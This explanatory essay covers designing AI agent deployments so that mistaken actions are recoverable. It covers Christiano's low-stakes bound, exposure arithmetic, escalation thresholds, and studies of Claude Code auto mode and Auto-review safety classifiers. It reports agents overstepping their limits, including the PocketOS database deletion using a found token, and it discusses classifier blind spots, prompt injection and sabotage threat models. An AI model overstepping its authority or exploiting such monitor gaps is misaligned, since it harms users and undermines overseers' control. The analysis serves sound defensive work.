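# Making high-stakes AI decisions low-stakes through reversibility and deployment design

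## What makes a decision high-stakes or low-stakes?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that uses software tools to edit files, change database entries, move money and send messages. Its overseer is the person or group whose considered judgment it is supposed to follow. Overseers rarely have time to consider every action, so an agent may act on a prediction of what its overseer would decide, and some of those predictions will be wrong. Making high-stakes decisions low-stakes means arranging the agent's permissions, tools and surroundings so that a wrong prediction does little harm and someone can fix the result. Many of the methods, such as backups, test environments and gradual releases, have long been used in software engineering.

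Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent for customer support. The agent can edit customer records, issue refunds and send email. Its overseer is the head of support, together with whoever else sets the firm's policies on refunds and privacy. If the agent handles 2,000 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take about 67 hours of human work a day, more than eight full-time jobs, and customers would have to wait for their requests to be checked.

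### Acting on a predicted answer

Approving requests takes time, and people who approve a long run of harmless ones also tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of its permission prompts. A developer could face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. Most were probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users had stopped reading. A controlled test provides stronger evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for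 a product that replaces the prompts. Those facts less easily explain the decline over a session, although bored testers may well tire faster than people protecting their own work.

Long tasks make the problem worse. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests this is likely partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

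A learned proxy is a model whose judgment stands in for the overseer's when the overseer isn't consulted. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a pure form of the idea. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it predicts the answer a human would give and acts on that prediction. With a tiny probability, say 0.001%, it also consults a human or a committee, who may take hours to answer and may do so long after the action. One person can then oversee many machines and still think longer about each case than a reviewer working in real time. The rare consultations keep the human in practice and give the model answers to learn from.

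Written rules would also save the overseer's attention, but they fail in situations their writers did not foresee. A good enough predictor still identifies the objections an overseer would have raised in those situations.

Claude Code's auto mode is a commercial system similar to this scheme. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, examines each action and blocks those it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic found that it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test above and let through the other 116 of 1,053. Each of those 116 is a proxy error, a case in which the learned proxy allows or chooses something the overseer would have refused on reflection. The definition specifies "on reflection" because most of the human testers also approved the dangerous command, and a tired reviewer's approval is not a good standard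 for the proxy. Whether an 11% error rate is tolerable or disastrous depends on what happens after each error.

### The cycle of correction

Relying on a proxy depends on a cycle of correction. When the agent takes a wrong action, people notice, stop it from repeating the mistake, and repair the damage. Engineers then retrain the proxy to judge similar cases better.

Suppose the support firm stops refunding sale items on a Monday, but the proxy's training data still reflect the old policy. By Thursday the agent has issued twelve refunds of $30 that the head of support would have refused. An accountant spots them in a weekly check. That afternoon the firm writes off the $360 and blocks all refunds on sale items, which also delays a few legitimate claims for faulty goods. Over the next week engineers add the twelve cases to the training data, along with some correct decisions, and then lift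 the block. The proxy misjudged every one of these refunds for four days, but the errors did little harm.

Noticing a mistake is the step that a firm can most easily take for granted. At Christiano's illustrative rate of one consultation per 100,000 decisions, and with one decision per request, the support agent would consult a human about once every fifty days. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on Arbital, explains how such samples are still useful. If cases are picked for review purely at random, after the system has made its decision, they cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so good behaviour on the sample is evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Continual sampling also keeps the proxy up to date as the world changes. But it is unlikely to catch any one bad refund, so the firm still needs its accountant, customer complaints and some automatic monitoring.

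Now suppose the proxy approves an email to one customer with another customer's order history attached. A colleague may notice within a minute, far sooner than the accountant noticed the refunds. The firm can then halt the agent, apologise and retrain the proxy to protect future customers, but the recipient still has the file.

In a low-stakes setting, a few decisions can't matter much, because people correct errors before they do great harm. A setting is high-stakes if one decision, or a few, can do serious harm before anyone can correct it. The refunds are low-stakes, while the misdirected file is high-stakes, at least if the order history contains anything sensitive. The overseer has to judge how much harm counts as serious, since a loss that a large retailer writes off could close a small one.

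In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano explained why the low-stakes setting is much easier. Given an adequate measure of what people care about, it is enough to keep retraining the system while it acts. The system may behave badly for a while when conditions change, but the new data eventually correct it. Christiano, who has also stated the low-stakes condition mathematically, stressed that it describes the domain, not the algorithm. In a low-stakes domain, it is "impossible to mess things up super fast". He offered this as an assumption that lets researchers set one difficulty aside and work on another. But a firm with a live agent has to find out whether the assumption holds for its own systems, and where it doesn't, the firm can sometimes make it hold.

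Human attention is still worthwhile when a decision remains high-stakes. Even when Anthropic made auto mode the default, it advised users to keep personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on).

### Size, probability and appearance

The size of a task is a bad guide to its stakes, though people often judge by it. The support firm could ask its agent to redraft all 600 of its help articles, which would take a person weeks, but an editor can discard every draft if they are unpublished and the originals remain. A much smaller task can do more harm. In April 2026, a programming agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses, with a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*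 reports that the same request removed the backups attached to the storage volume, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

A decision's stakes depend on how much harm an error would do, not on how likely the error is. Multiplying the two gives the decision's expected harm. Christiano gave Filan the extreme example of a system that works well on all but one in every quadrillion decisions, and on that one sets about killing everybody. Its decisions are high-stakes despite its superb average record. A proxy that files one support ticket in five under the wrong heading performs badly, but its decisions are low-stakes because a colleague moves the ticket and carries on. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) makes a similar distinction when it classifies agents' actions, treating reversibility separately from the severity of an action's effects and the model's confidence. The support firm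 can spend money on training a more accurate proxy or on reducing the harm its errors do, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other.

How alarming an action looks is a poor guide to whether it can be undone. A programmer can easily recover from deleting a build folder, even though the command looks destructive, because the folder holds only files that a compiler can generate again from source code. Sending an email looks routine, but it can't be recalled once the recipient has read it. When Anthropic had its Claude model classify 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents, only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, "such as sending an email to a customer".

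The figure is only partly reassuring. It still amounts to some 8,000 actions in the sample, though many of those may have been trivial, since an irreversible action can have minor consequences, such as an email that gives the wrong delivery date. A more basic weakness of the estimate is that Claude judged each tool call on its own, with little information about the systems customers had built around it, so it often couldn't tell whether a deleted record had a copy somewhere else.

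### The same edit in different surroundings

The stakes of a decision depend on its context as well as on the action itself. For example, the command "git push", which copies code to a shared repository, is routine when the repository is the team's private one but leaks the code when the repository is public. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the destination before the code is sent.

Suppose the support agent misreads an instruction and overwrites the postal addresses of 400 customers in the firm's database. If the firm has an independent backup from the previous night, an engineer who learns of the mistake in the morning can copy the old addresses back and check whether any customer had changed an address in the meantime. The damage is a morning's work and perhaps a few lost parcels. If there is no backup, the firm must write to all 400 customers to ask where they live. Some will not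 answer, and their orders will go astray for months. The agent, the proxy, the instruction and the edit are the same in both cases, so the difference in harm comes from the backup.

A backup is independent only if the access that lets the agent change the database does not also let it destroy the backup. The PocketOS incident shows how easily this condition fails, and how the surrounding system can still make recovery possible. According to Railway's own version of events, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. Nobody had told it to delete anything; it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. If a person had deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard, the company would have held the deletion for 48 hours and allowed a cancellation.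 The agent used the programming interface (API), which deleted the volume immediately and made the customer's backups appear to be gone too. Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups, and it recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery as apparently complete, after early messages to the founder had suggested that nothing could be saved.

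Another Railway customer fared worse that month, and the mistake was apparently a person's. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) describes trying to fix a conflict between two storage volumes and using the same API call to delete the one with the production data. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The exchange stops there, with no sign that anyone searched the disaster copies.

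After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour grace period to cover deletions made through the API. This did not make agents on the platform more accurate, but somebody now has two days to notice and cancel a mistaken deletion. For many firms, that is enough to make the decision low-stakes. The grace period helps with lost data, but a backup cannot undo a disclosure, as Waghmare and Sufi point out. If the agent had posted the PocketOS database on a public website, neither the grace period nor the offsite copy would have helped.

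The support firm can alter its agent's surroundings in several ways:

- An undo mechanism keeps the earlier version of a customer record so that someone can put it back.
- A sandbox limits which files, networks and accounts the agent's actions can reach.
- A rate limit caps how many refunds or emails the agent can issue in an hour.
- A delay holds an email or a deletion for a fixed time, during which a person can cancel it.
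- A staged rollout applies a change, such as a new refund policy, to a small share of customers first and widens it only if nothing goes wrong.
- Splitting an action into reviewable steps lets a person inspect, say, the list of 400 address changes before the agent writes any of them to the database.

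## How much harm can a wrong prediction do before it is corrected?

Few firms can afford all of these measures, so they need a way to compare, for example, a backup with a rate limit. The two most important quantities are how much harm one decision can do and how many decisions the agent makes before somebody corrects it. In 2021, Christiano used these quantities to define the low-stakes setting mathematically. His definition concerns the long run and doesn't give a firm a figure in pounds, but a rougher calculation with the same quantities does. That calculation also helps a firm decide when an agent should stop and ask its overseer.

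### Christiano's definition

An AI system makes a series of T decisions. For each decision t, it receives an input x[t] and returns an output y[t]. For the support agent, x[t] might be a customer's refund request and y[t] the decision to pay or refuse.

Christiano measures the value of a single decision as U[t](y), the expected utility if the system gives the output y at step t and then makes every later decision as an aligned system would. Expected utility means how good the results are on average, by the overseer's standards, and an aligned system is one that decides as the overseer would want. The assumption about later decisions separates the harm done by each mistake. Without it, the harm counted for Monday's bad refund would include the harm from whatever the agent got wrong on Tuesday.

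Rho (ρ) is the largest difference in U[t] that the choice of output can make at any one step. If the agent can only issue refunds of up to £40, ρ is about £40. If it can also delete the customer database, ρ is the harm from losing the database, even if the agent almost never deletes anything.

The latency, k, is the number of steps the system takes to learn from experience. By the time it makes decision t + k, engineers have trained it on everything up to step t. An agent that issues 1,000 refunds a day and takes two days to retrain has a k of 2,000.

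A system meets Christiano's low-stakes goal if its total utility stays within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, meaning that for large T the shortfall is at most a fixed multiple of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the limit on the average shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. For example, when T rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000 decisions, the limit on the total shortfall grows tenfold, while the limit on the average falls to a tenth of its earlier value.

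The product ρk is the most harm the system could do before it is retrained. Christiano's bound is useful only when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. For example, if ρk is as large as the value of everything a firm owns, limiting the firm's losses to some multiple of ρk doesn't help it.

### The regret argument

Regret, as a mathematical term, is the gap between what the best decisions would have achieved and what the actual decisions achieved. Christiano argued that ordinary retraining keeps regret within his limit. He worked through the case where k is 1, meaning engineers retrain the system after every decision, and expected longer delays to behave similarly.

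Write y[t] for the system's actual output and y\*[t] for the output of an aligned model. If the aligned model makes every decision, the total utility is U[1](y\*[1]). The actual total is U[T](y[T]), since no decisions remain after the last one. To get from one total to the other, replace the aligned decisions with the actual ones, one at a time. U[t](y[t]) is the value of making the actual decisions up to step t and aligned ones from then on. U[t+1](y\*[t+1]) describes exactly the same course of events, so the two are equal. All the intermediate terms therefore cancel, which leaves

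regret = the sum, over every step t, of U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t])

For example, suppose three decisions would be worth 100 in total if the aligned model made them all. The system's first decision lowers this to 97, its second makes no difference, and its third lowers it to 92. The regret is 3 + 0 + 5 = 8. The long-run harm is the sum of the harm from each decision, and no single decision can do more than ρ of harm.

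Engineers can treat each decision's shortfall as a loss and train the system to reduce it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a model slightly after each example in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Mathematicians have proved that if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where training could get stuck), regret under SGD grows no faster than √T. Multiplying this bound by the size of the losses and the latency gives O(ρk√T).

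This result doesn't require future inputs to resemble past ones, so a change of refund policy does only limited harm in a low-stakes setting. But the guarantee covers only the sequence as a whole, so an agent could make a thousand bad decisions in a row and still satisfy it if T is large enough.

### What the argument needs

Christiano's argument requires a correct objective, meaning a training signal that is right, on average, about how good each decision was. He accepted that nobody can calculate U[t] exactly, because the best decision may depend on facts that come to light years later. He therefore required only that a model do as well as the aligned model in expectation, given the uncertainty at the time.

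Systematic mistakes in the feedback are more damaging. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the bound, O(ρk√T + ρε′T), for a system that still errs on a fraction ε′ of cases after successful training. The added term grows in proportion to T, so its average per decision stays constant. If the head of support's feedback leads the agent to approve one bad refund in every hundred, at £40 each and 1,000 refunds a day, the firm loses £146,000 a year, and more training on the same feedback won't reduce the loss.

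The proof also assumes a convex loss, and a neural network's loss isn't convex. Christiano acknowledged this but replied that imperfect training holds back the aligned model too. If SGD can't find the best possible network, the fair comparison is with the best model the same kind of training could produce. He added that any satisfactory alignment method requires showing that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that the regret bound requires roughly this. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with such a bound, and he was prepared to change his mind if later ones weren't.

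This is a reasonable argument for expecting something like the bound, but it isn't a proof. The argument also makes the bound less useful to a firm that wants to compare the agent with its own staff, who may do better than any network the firm could have trained.

Finally, retraining has to continue. If the firm trains its agent for a year and then freezes it, the bound doesn't cover the next change of policy. The agent must also be unable to damage the process that corrects it, for example by deleting the records that engineers use for training.

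Buhl and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, describe how a developer might meet these conditions with a much more capable system. Their hypothetical agent does AI research in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a report resembling a research paper. They assume that every error is the worst one possible and compare the number of errors in a run with the number that sabotage would take. An agent that takes 5,000 actions and errs on 0.1% of them makes about five errors per run. If sabotage takes fifty, one run is very unlikely to contain enough errors, but ten runs that could build on each other might. Staff therefore reset the data centre after each run to keep the runs separate.

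The argument fails in a high-stakes setting, both because a few errors are enough to cause a disaster and because retraining comes too late to stop the error rate from drifting. Buhl and colleagues don't consider the argument strong with current techniques, even when the stakes are low.

### Estimating exposure

Even where its assumptions hold, a firm can't use the O(ρk√T) bound to estimate what it might lose next week. The notation omits a constant whose value is unknown, and the bound is very loose over short periods. If k is 2,000 and the constant is 1, the bound drops below ρT (the loss if every decision goes as badly as possible) only after four million decisions. At 1,000 decisions a day, that takes about eleven years.

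A rule of thumb gives a more practical figure. It is new here and not part of Christiano's work:

exposure = share of decisions that are wrong × decisions per day × days of correction delay × loss per error × share not recovered

Exposure is the total harm that errors can do during the correction delay, minus whatever the firm can recover. The correction delay is the time from a wrong action until someone finds and stops its cause. It can be much shorter than retraining takes, because the firm can switch the agent off first.

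Suppose a retailer's support agent issues 1,000 refunds a day. One per cent of them are wrong, each wrong refund costs £40, and the firm needs two days to find and stop the cause. If it gets none of the money back, it loses 0.01 × 1,000 × 2 × £40, or £800. If every refund is wrong, the loss is £80,000. An undo mechanism that recovers 90% of the money cuts these losses to £80 and £8,000.

The firm needs both estimates. The £800 is an average. If errors are independent, the actual loss will usually be close to it, with about twenty wrong refunds in two days and rarely more than thirty. But a proxy's errors often have a common cause. The firm may change its policy, or a customer may discover a phrase that always gets a refund and post it online. Most of the next 2,000 decisions could then be wrong. The £80,000 is the limit on the loss in that case, and equals Christiano's ρk (£40 × 2,000). Making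 the proxy more accurate on ordinary requests reduces the average loss without changing this limit.

Each design measure works mainly on one factor:

| Measure | Factor it mainly reduces |
|---|---|
| More accurate proxy | Share of decisions that are wrong |
| Splitting an action into reviewable steps | Share of decisions that are wrong, since a person can stop some before they take effect |
| Rate limit | Decisions per day |
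| Staged rollout | Decisions per day that a change affects |
| Monitoring and random audits | Days of correction delay |
| Sandbox | Loss per error |
| Delay before an action takes effect | Share not recovered |
| Undo mechanism or independent backup | Share not recovered |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one halves the exposure, so the firm can start with whichever it can halve with the least disruption. Limiting the agent to 500 refunds a day reduces exposure as much as finding errors in one day instead of two, but it also makes honest customers wait. The formula adds up separate losses, so its estimate will be too low if many small errors together do more harm than the sum of those losses.

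Correcting an agent quickly doesn't reduce the harm from an error that can happen only once. Suppose the agent can delete the firm's only copy of its customer and accounting records, at a cost of £5 million. The number of requests per day affects how soon a wrong deletion is likely, but not how much it costs. The first wrong deletion does all the damage, so stopping the agent a second later saves nothing. In Christiano's terms, ρ alone is about as large as everything at stake, so even a k of 1 gives no protection. The firm has to prevent the loss or make it smaller, by taking away the agent's permission to delete records or by keeping a backup that the agent can't reach. If the backup restores 99% of the value, £50,000 remains at risk.

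### When to ask the overseer

An agent can avoid some errors by asking first, but each question takes up somebody's time. Let p be the probability that the proxy is wrong about an action, L the loss that would remain after any recovery, and c the cost of asking. If the agent acts on the proxy's judgment, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks and the overseer answers correctly, the cost is c. The agent should therefore ask when

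p × L > c

Suppose a question costs £2 of staff time and the proxy has a 1% chance of being wrong. An action that could lose £5,000 has an expected loss of £50, so the agent should ask. If the firm can recover 98% of that £5,000, only £100 remains at risk and the expected loss falls to £1, so relying on the proxy is cheaper even though it is no more accurate. At this error rate and cost of asking, asking saves money only when the unrecovered loss would exceed £200. Asking about every £40 refund would cost the firm £2,000 a day to prevent about £400 of errors.

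Overseers can also be wrong. If the overseer errs with probability h, asking them is worthwhile only when (p − h) × L > c. On the £5,000 action, a careful reviewer who errs in 0.2% of cases still saves £40 on average, while a tired one who errs as often as the proxy costs £2 and saves nothing. In the Claude Code test, the classifier did far better than the people, so referring the dangerous command to them would have made things worse.

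Chow published an equivalent rule in 1970 for classifiers that may abstain (decline to answer). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives its standard form. If an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of d, the classifier should abstain whenever the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − d or less. With d at 0.2, it answers only when that probability is above 80%.

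For an agent, d is the cost of asking divided by the unrecovered loss. With £5,000 at risk, the £2 question gives a d of 0.0004, so the agent should act alone only if it is more than 99.96% sure. With £100 at risk, it needs to be more than 98% sure. The proxy's 99% falls between the two thresholds, so it should act alone if the undo is available and ask if it isn't. Using the same confidence threshold for every action would be a mistake, since actions differ so much in the loss they leave. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this with a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of abstaining varies from case to case.

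A threshold of 99.96% is also very hard to check. To be 95% confident that the proxy is wrong less than once in 2,500 cases, the firm must review about 7,500 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. For the 98% threshold, 150 decisions without an error would be enough. Making an action easier to reverse therefore lets the firm rely on the proxy with far less evidence about its accuracy.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models that can escalate a decision to a person, and proves that a consistent bias in the model's confidence raises the expected cost. For instance, a proxy that reports 99% confidence but is right only 97.5% of the time will act when £100 is at risk, even though it should ask because its true expected loss is £2.50.

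Language models don't reliably apply the rule unaided. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a loan application would succeed, told them how accurate a simple prediction was, and recorded when the models escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so when it was 91%. The researchers told Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, that an error was four times as bad as escalating. Its share of correct choices rose only from 62% to 64%, but reached 79% when they also let it reason at length.

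Training the same model to write out the expected cost made its choices almost perfect when the prompt included the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made up its own estimates, and about 84% of its choices were correct. The arithmetic is evidently easy to teach, even to a small model, but estimating p is harder.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a cruder rule. The agent asks a human if its confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. A firm can apply this rule without estimating the loss from each action. But sending an email is irreversible, so the support agent would have to ask before every reply, even one that only gives the shop's opening hours.

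An agent often has options besides acting and asking. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, consider four: asking the user, searching for information without changing anything, taking a reversible action, and taking an irreversible one. They score each option by its probability of success, minus weighted penalties for the interaction it requires and for the probability of taking an irreversible action without the required authorisation. To see what each option led to, they copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every permitted option from each, for a total of 3,115 trials. They then trained a small model to choose among the options for a separate agent, which raised that agent's overall benchmark score by up to 0.0575.

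The gain is modest. Even when the agent began with a question to the user, about 4% of trials included a critical error. The researchers controlled only one step in each trial, and the agent then finished the task in its own way, so even a well-timed question didn't make the rest of the task safe.

Long tasks also make p harder to estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that accurate confidence at each step does not give accurate confidence in the whole task, because errors at different steps tend to be related. An agent with a 1% chance of error at each of 50 steps could make a mistake in anywhere from 1% of its tasks, if its errors always occur together, to 50%, if no task contains more than one. Lin and colleagues argue that the useful quantity is how much stepping in now would change the outcome, which they call the intervention advantage.

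For losses that would ruin the firm, p × L is a poor guide. If the chance of wrongly deleting the £5 million records is one in ten million, the expected loss is 50p, so under the rule the agent should not spend £2 on a question. Few managers would accept that, partly because nobody could verify such a small probability. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also weighs the cost of asking against the cost of a wrong action or its reversal, but it handles such losses with a separate limit on the probability of a severe loss. It also bars the agent from acting when its authorisation is unknown, though the agent may still ask for permission.

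### Random audits

When the agent acts alone, the firm still has to find its errors, which it can do by having staff check a random share q of decisions afterwards. Each wrong decision has probability q of being checked, so reviewers find the first after about 1/q wrong decisions on average. If staff check 5% of refunds, that is about twenty wrong refunds. At ten wrong refunds a day, this takes about two days, the same as the correction delay in the earlier example. Checking fifty refunds a day at £2 each costs £100 daily.

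The loss before discovery doesn't depend on how often the agent errs, because a higher error rate also brings discovery sooner. Twenty wrong refunds cost £800 whether they build up over two days or two months. This makes audits especially valuable when a fault affects every decision at once. If staff check the sampled refunds immediately and halt the agent at the first error, they will probably stop it within a few dozen refunds, long before the loss approaches £80,000. If they check only at the end of the day, the agent can issue 1,000 wrong refunds first, at a cost of £40,000.

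These figures are averages, and an unlucky firm can do worse. The probability that the sample includes none of n wrong decisions is (1 − q)ⁿ. With a 5% sample, there is a 36% chance of missing all of the first twenty wrong refunds and about a 5% chance of missing all of the first sixty. If reviewers also fail to recognise half of the errors in the sample, the average number of wrong refunds that pass rises from twenty to forty.

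Christiano's illustrative consultation rate of 0.001% is much too low for this purpose. At ten wrong refunds a day, the first discovery would take about 27 years, after about 100,000 wrong refunds worth £4 million. Christiano points out in his essay on Arbital that many similar systems can share the training examples these consultations produce, but sparse checking still slows both learning and discovery. In a discussion of online guarantees, he noted that evaluating only a random fraction of decisions raises the limit on regret by the inverse of that fraction, so checking one in twenty makes the limit twenty times as large.

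A firm can also choose what share of cases to check based on the loss it is willing to accept. If each error costs L and the firm checks a fraction q of cases, the average loss before discovery is L/q. Keeping that average to £800 means checking 5% of £40 refunds and 50% of £400 refunds. Once a single error can cost £800, the firm has to check every case before the agent acts, because the first mistake would use up the whole allowance.

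## How well do models stand in for a human reviewer?

A firm that can't tolerate a single serious error has to check every action before the agent takes it, and people can rarely keep up. In 2026 several makers of programming agents gave this job to a second model. Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, in March, mainly for people who would otherwise have switched off Claude Code's permission prompts. In August it became the default on several subscription plans. By November, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, released similar reviewers, both called Auto-review.

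### Which actions reach the reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of action. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run without review. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because programmers normally keep these files under version control, which records each change for later inspection. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere on the machine.

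The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Most actions pass the fast filter, so the slower check rarely runs.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It removed the tool output because web pages and files can contain planted instructions (prompt injection). The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, and anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

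In one case that led to these rules, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete a batch of them. The classifier should block this command because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to the user.

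Auto mode therefore reviews the actions that an undo is least likely to fix. But edits inside the project can still do harm. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that involve operating software systems. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which the classifier never examined. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same result by editing the files that record the system's state. Version control can restore such a file but can't reverse what another program did after reading it.

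OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox. By default, it can edit files in its own workspace but can't use the network, and it needs approval for actions beyond these limits, such as downloading a package. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that can answer these requests in place of a person. This reviewer receives the conversation, including tool output, and follows a written policy against actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations. Firms can adapt the policy.

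*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 10,000 agent actions from internal use at OpenAI to illustrate how Auto-review reduces interruptions. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer route, so it stopped for a person only three times. OpenAI estimates that Auto-review generally causes roughly 200 times fewer stops than manual approval.

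The number of stops measures convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would cause none. The approval rate of about 99% is also weak evidence of good judgment. Trębacz and colleagues measured it on requests that users had approved, so it mostly shows that the reviewer rarely blocks what users would allow. Dangerous requests were too rare in real use to test the reviewer's safety, so the researchers created artificial ones. The reviewer refused 90.3% of those in which an overeager agent went beyond its instructions. The researchers also warn that testers managed to mislead the reviewer, and that it never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox.

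Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides, which helps with a command such as "python script.py", whose effect depends on the script. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. They tested it on 6,122 labelled cases from about twelve hours of their colleagues' work, plus artificial dangerous ones. They also ran the same case repeatedly and took a split result, such as six approvals and four blocks, as a sign that the policy was unclear. They don't report how often the reviewer allows dangerous actions, so their figures don't show how much harm it prevents.

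### What the reviewers miss

Anthropic published error rates of both kinds in March. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. On 52 real actions that overstepped an agent's instructions, it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out oversteps that nobody noticed.

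The fast filter alone would have missed 6.6% of the oversteps, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. The slower check removes about 810 wrong blocks in every 10,000 calls, but lets through about ten more of every hundred oversteps. If a wrong block costs £2 of somebody's time, the slower check saves £1,620 per 10,000 calls. If one of those calls is an overstep, the check is worth having unless an overstep does more than about £15,600 of harm. If ten are, the limit falls to about £1,560. In practice, a wrong block often costs less than £2 because the agent tries something else, which lowers both limits.

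In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared code, but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For instance, one user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no rewording that did more good than harm.

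The support firm could easily run into the same problem. If the head of support writes "get the complaints backlog down today", the agent might offer an angry customer a £900 refund. A reviewer could recognise that this is far above the usual amount and still treat the instruction as approval for it.

Ji and colleagues tested this kind of ambiguity with 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear, but the instructions left open exactly what the agent should change, or how much. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Even among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The researchers attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. That seems right, and it means that 17% isn't a fixed property of the classifier and that a user who gives vague instructions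 should expect a much worse proxy.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since Ji and colleagues tested it in the spring. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo held back others for a second test. In that test, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks are more malicious than an agent's usual mistakes, so the improvement may not carry over to cases where instructions are vague.

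In another commissioned test, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But Anthropic adds that attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves, not auto mode.

### Compared with whom?

A classifier with a miss rate of 11% or 17% may still do better than the person who would otherwise do the reviewing. In Anthropic's August study of 1,053 testers, the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. The testers' rate also fell as sessions got longer, while the classifier's stayed flat.

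The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. It missed 116, and the testers blocked only six of those, leaving 110 that both missed. Adding the testers as a second check on everything the classifier approved would therefore have prevented only six misses. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only about 5% of those it missed. Six catches are too few to prove much, but they suggest that people also tend to miss the commands that the model misses.

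Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as the deletion of rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

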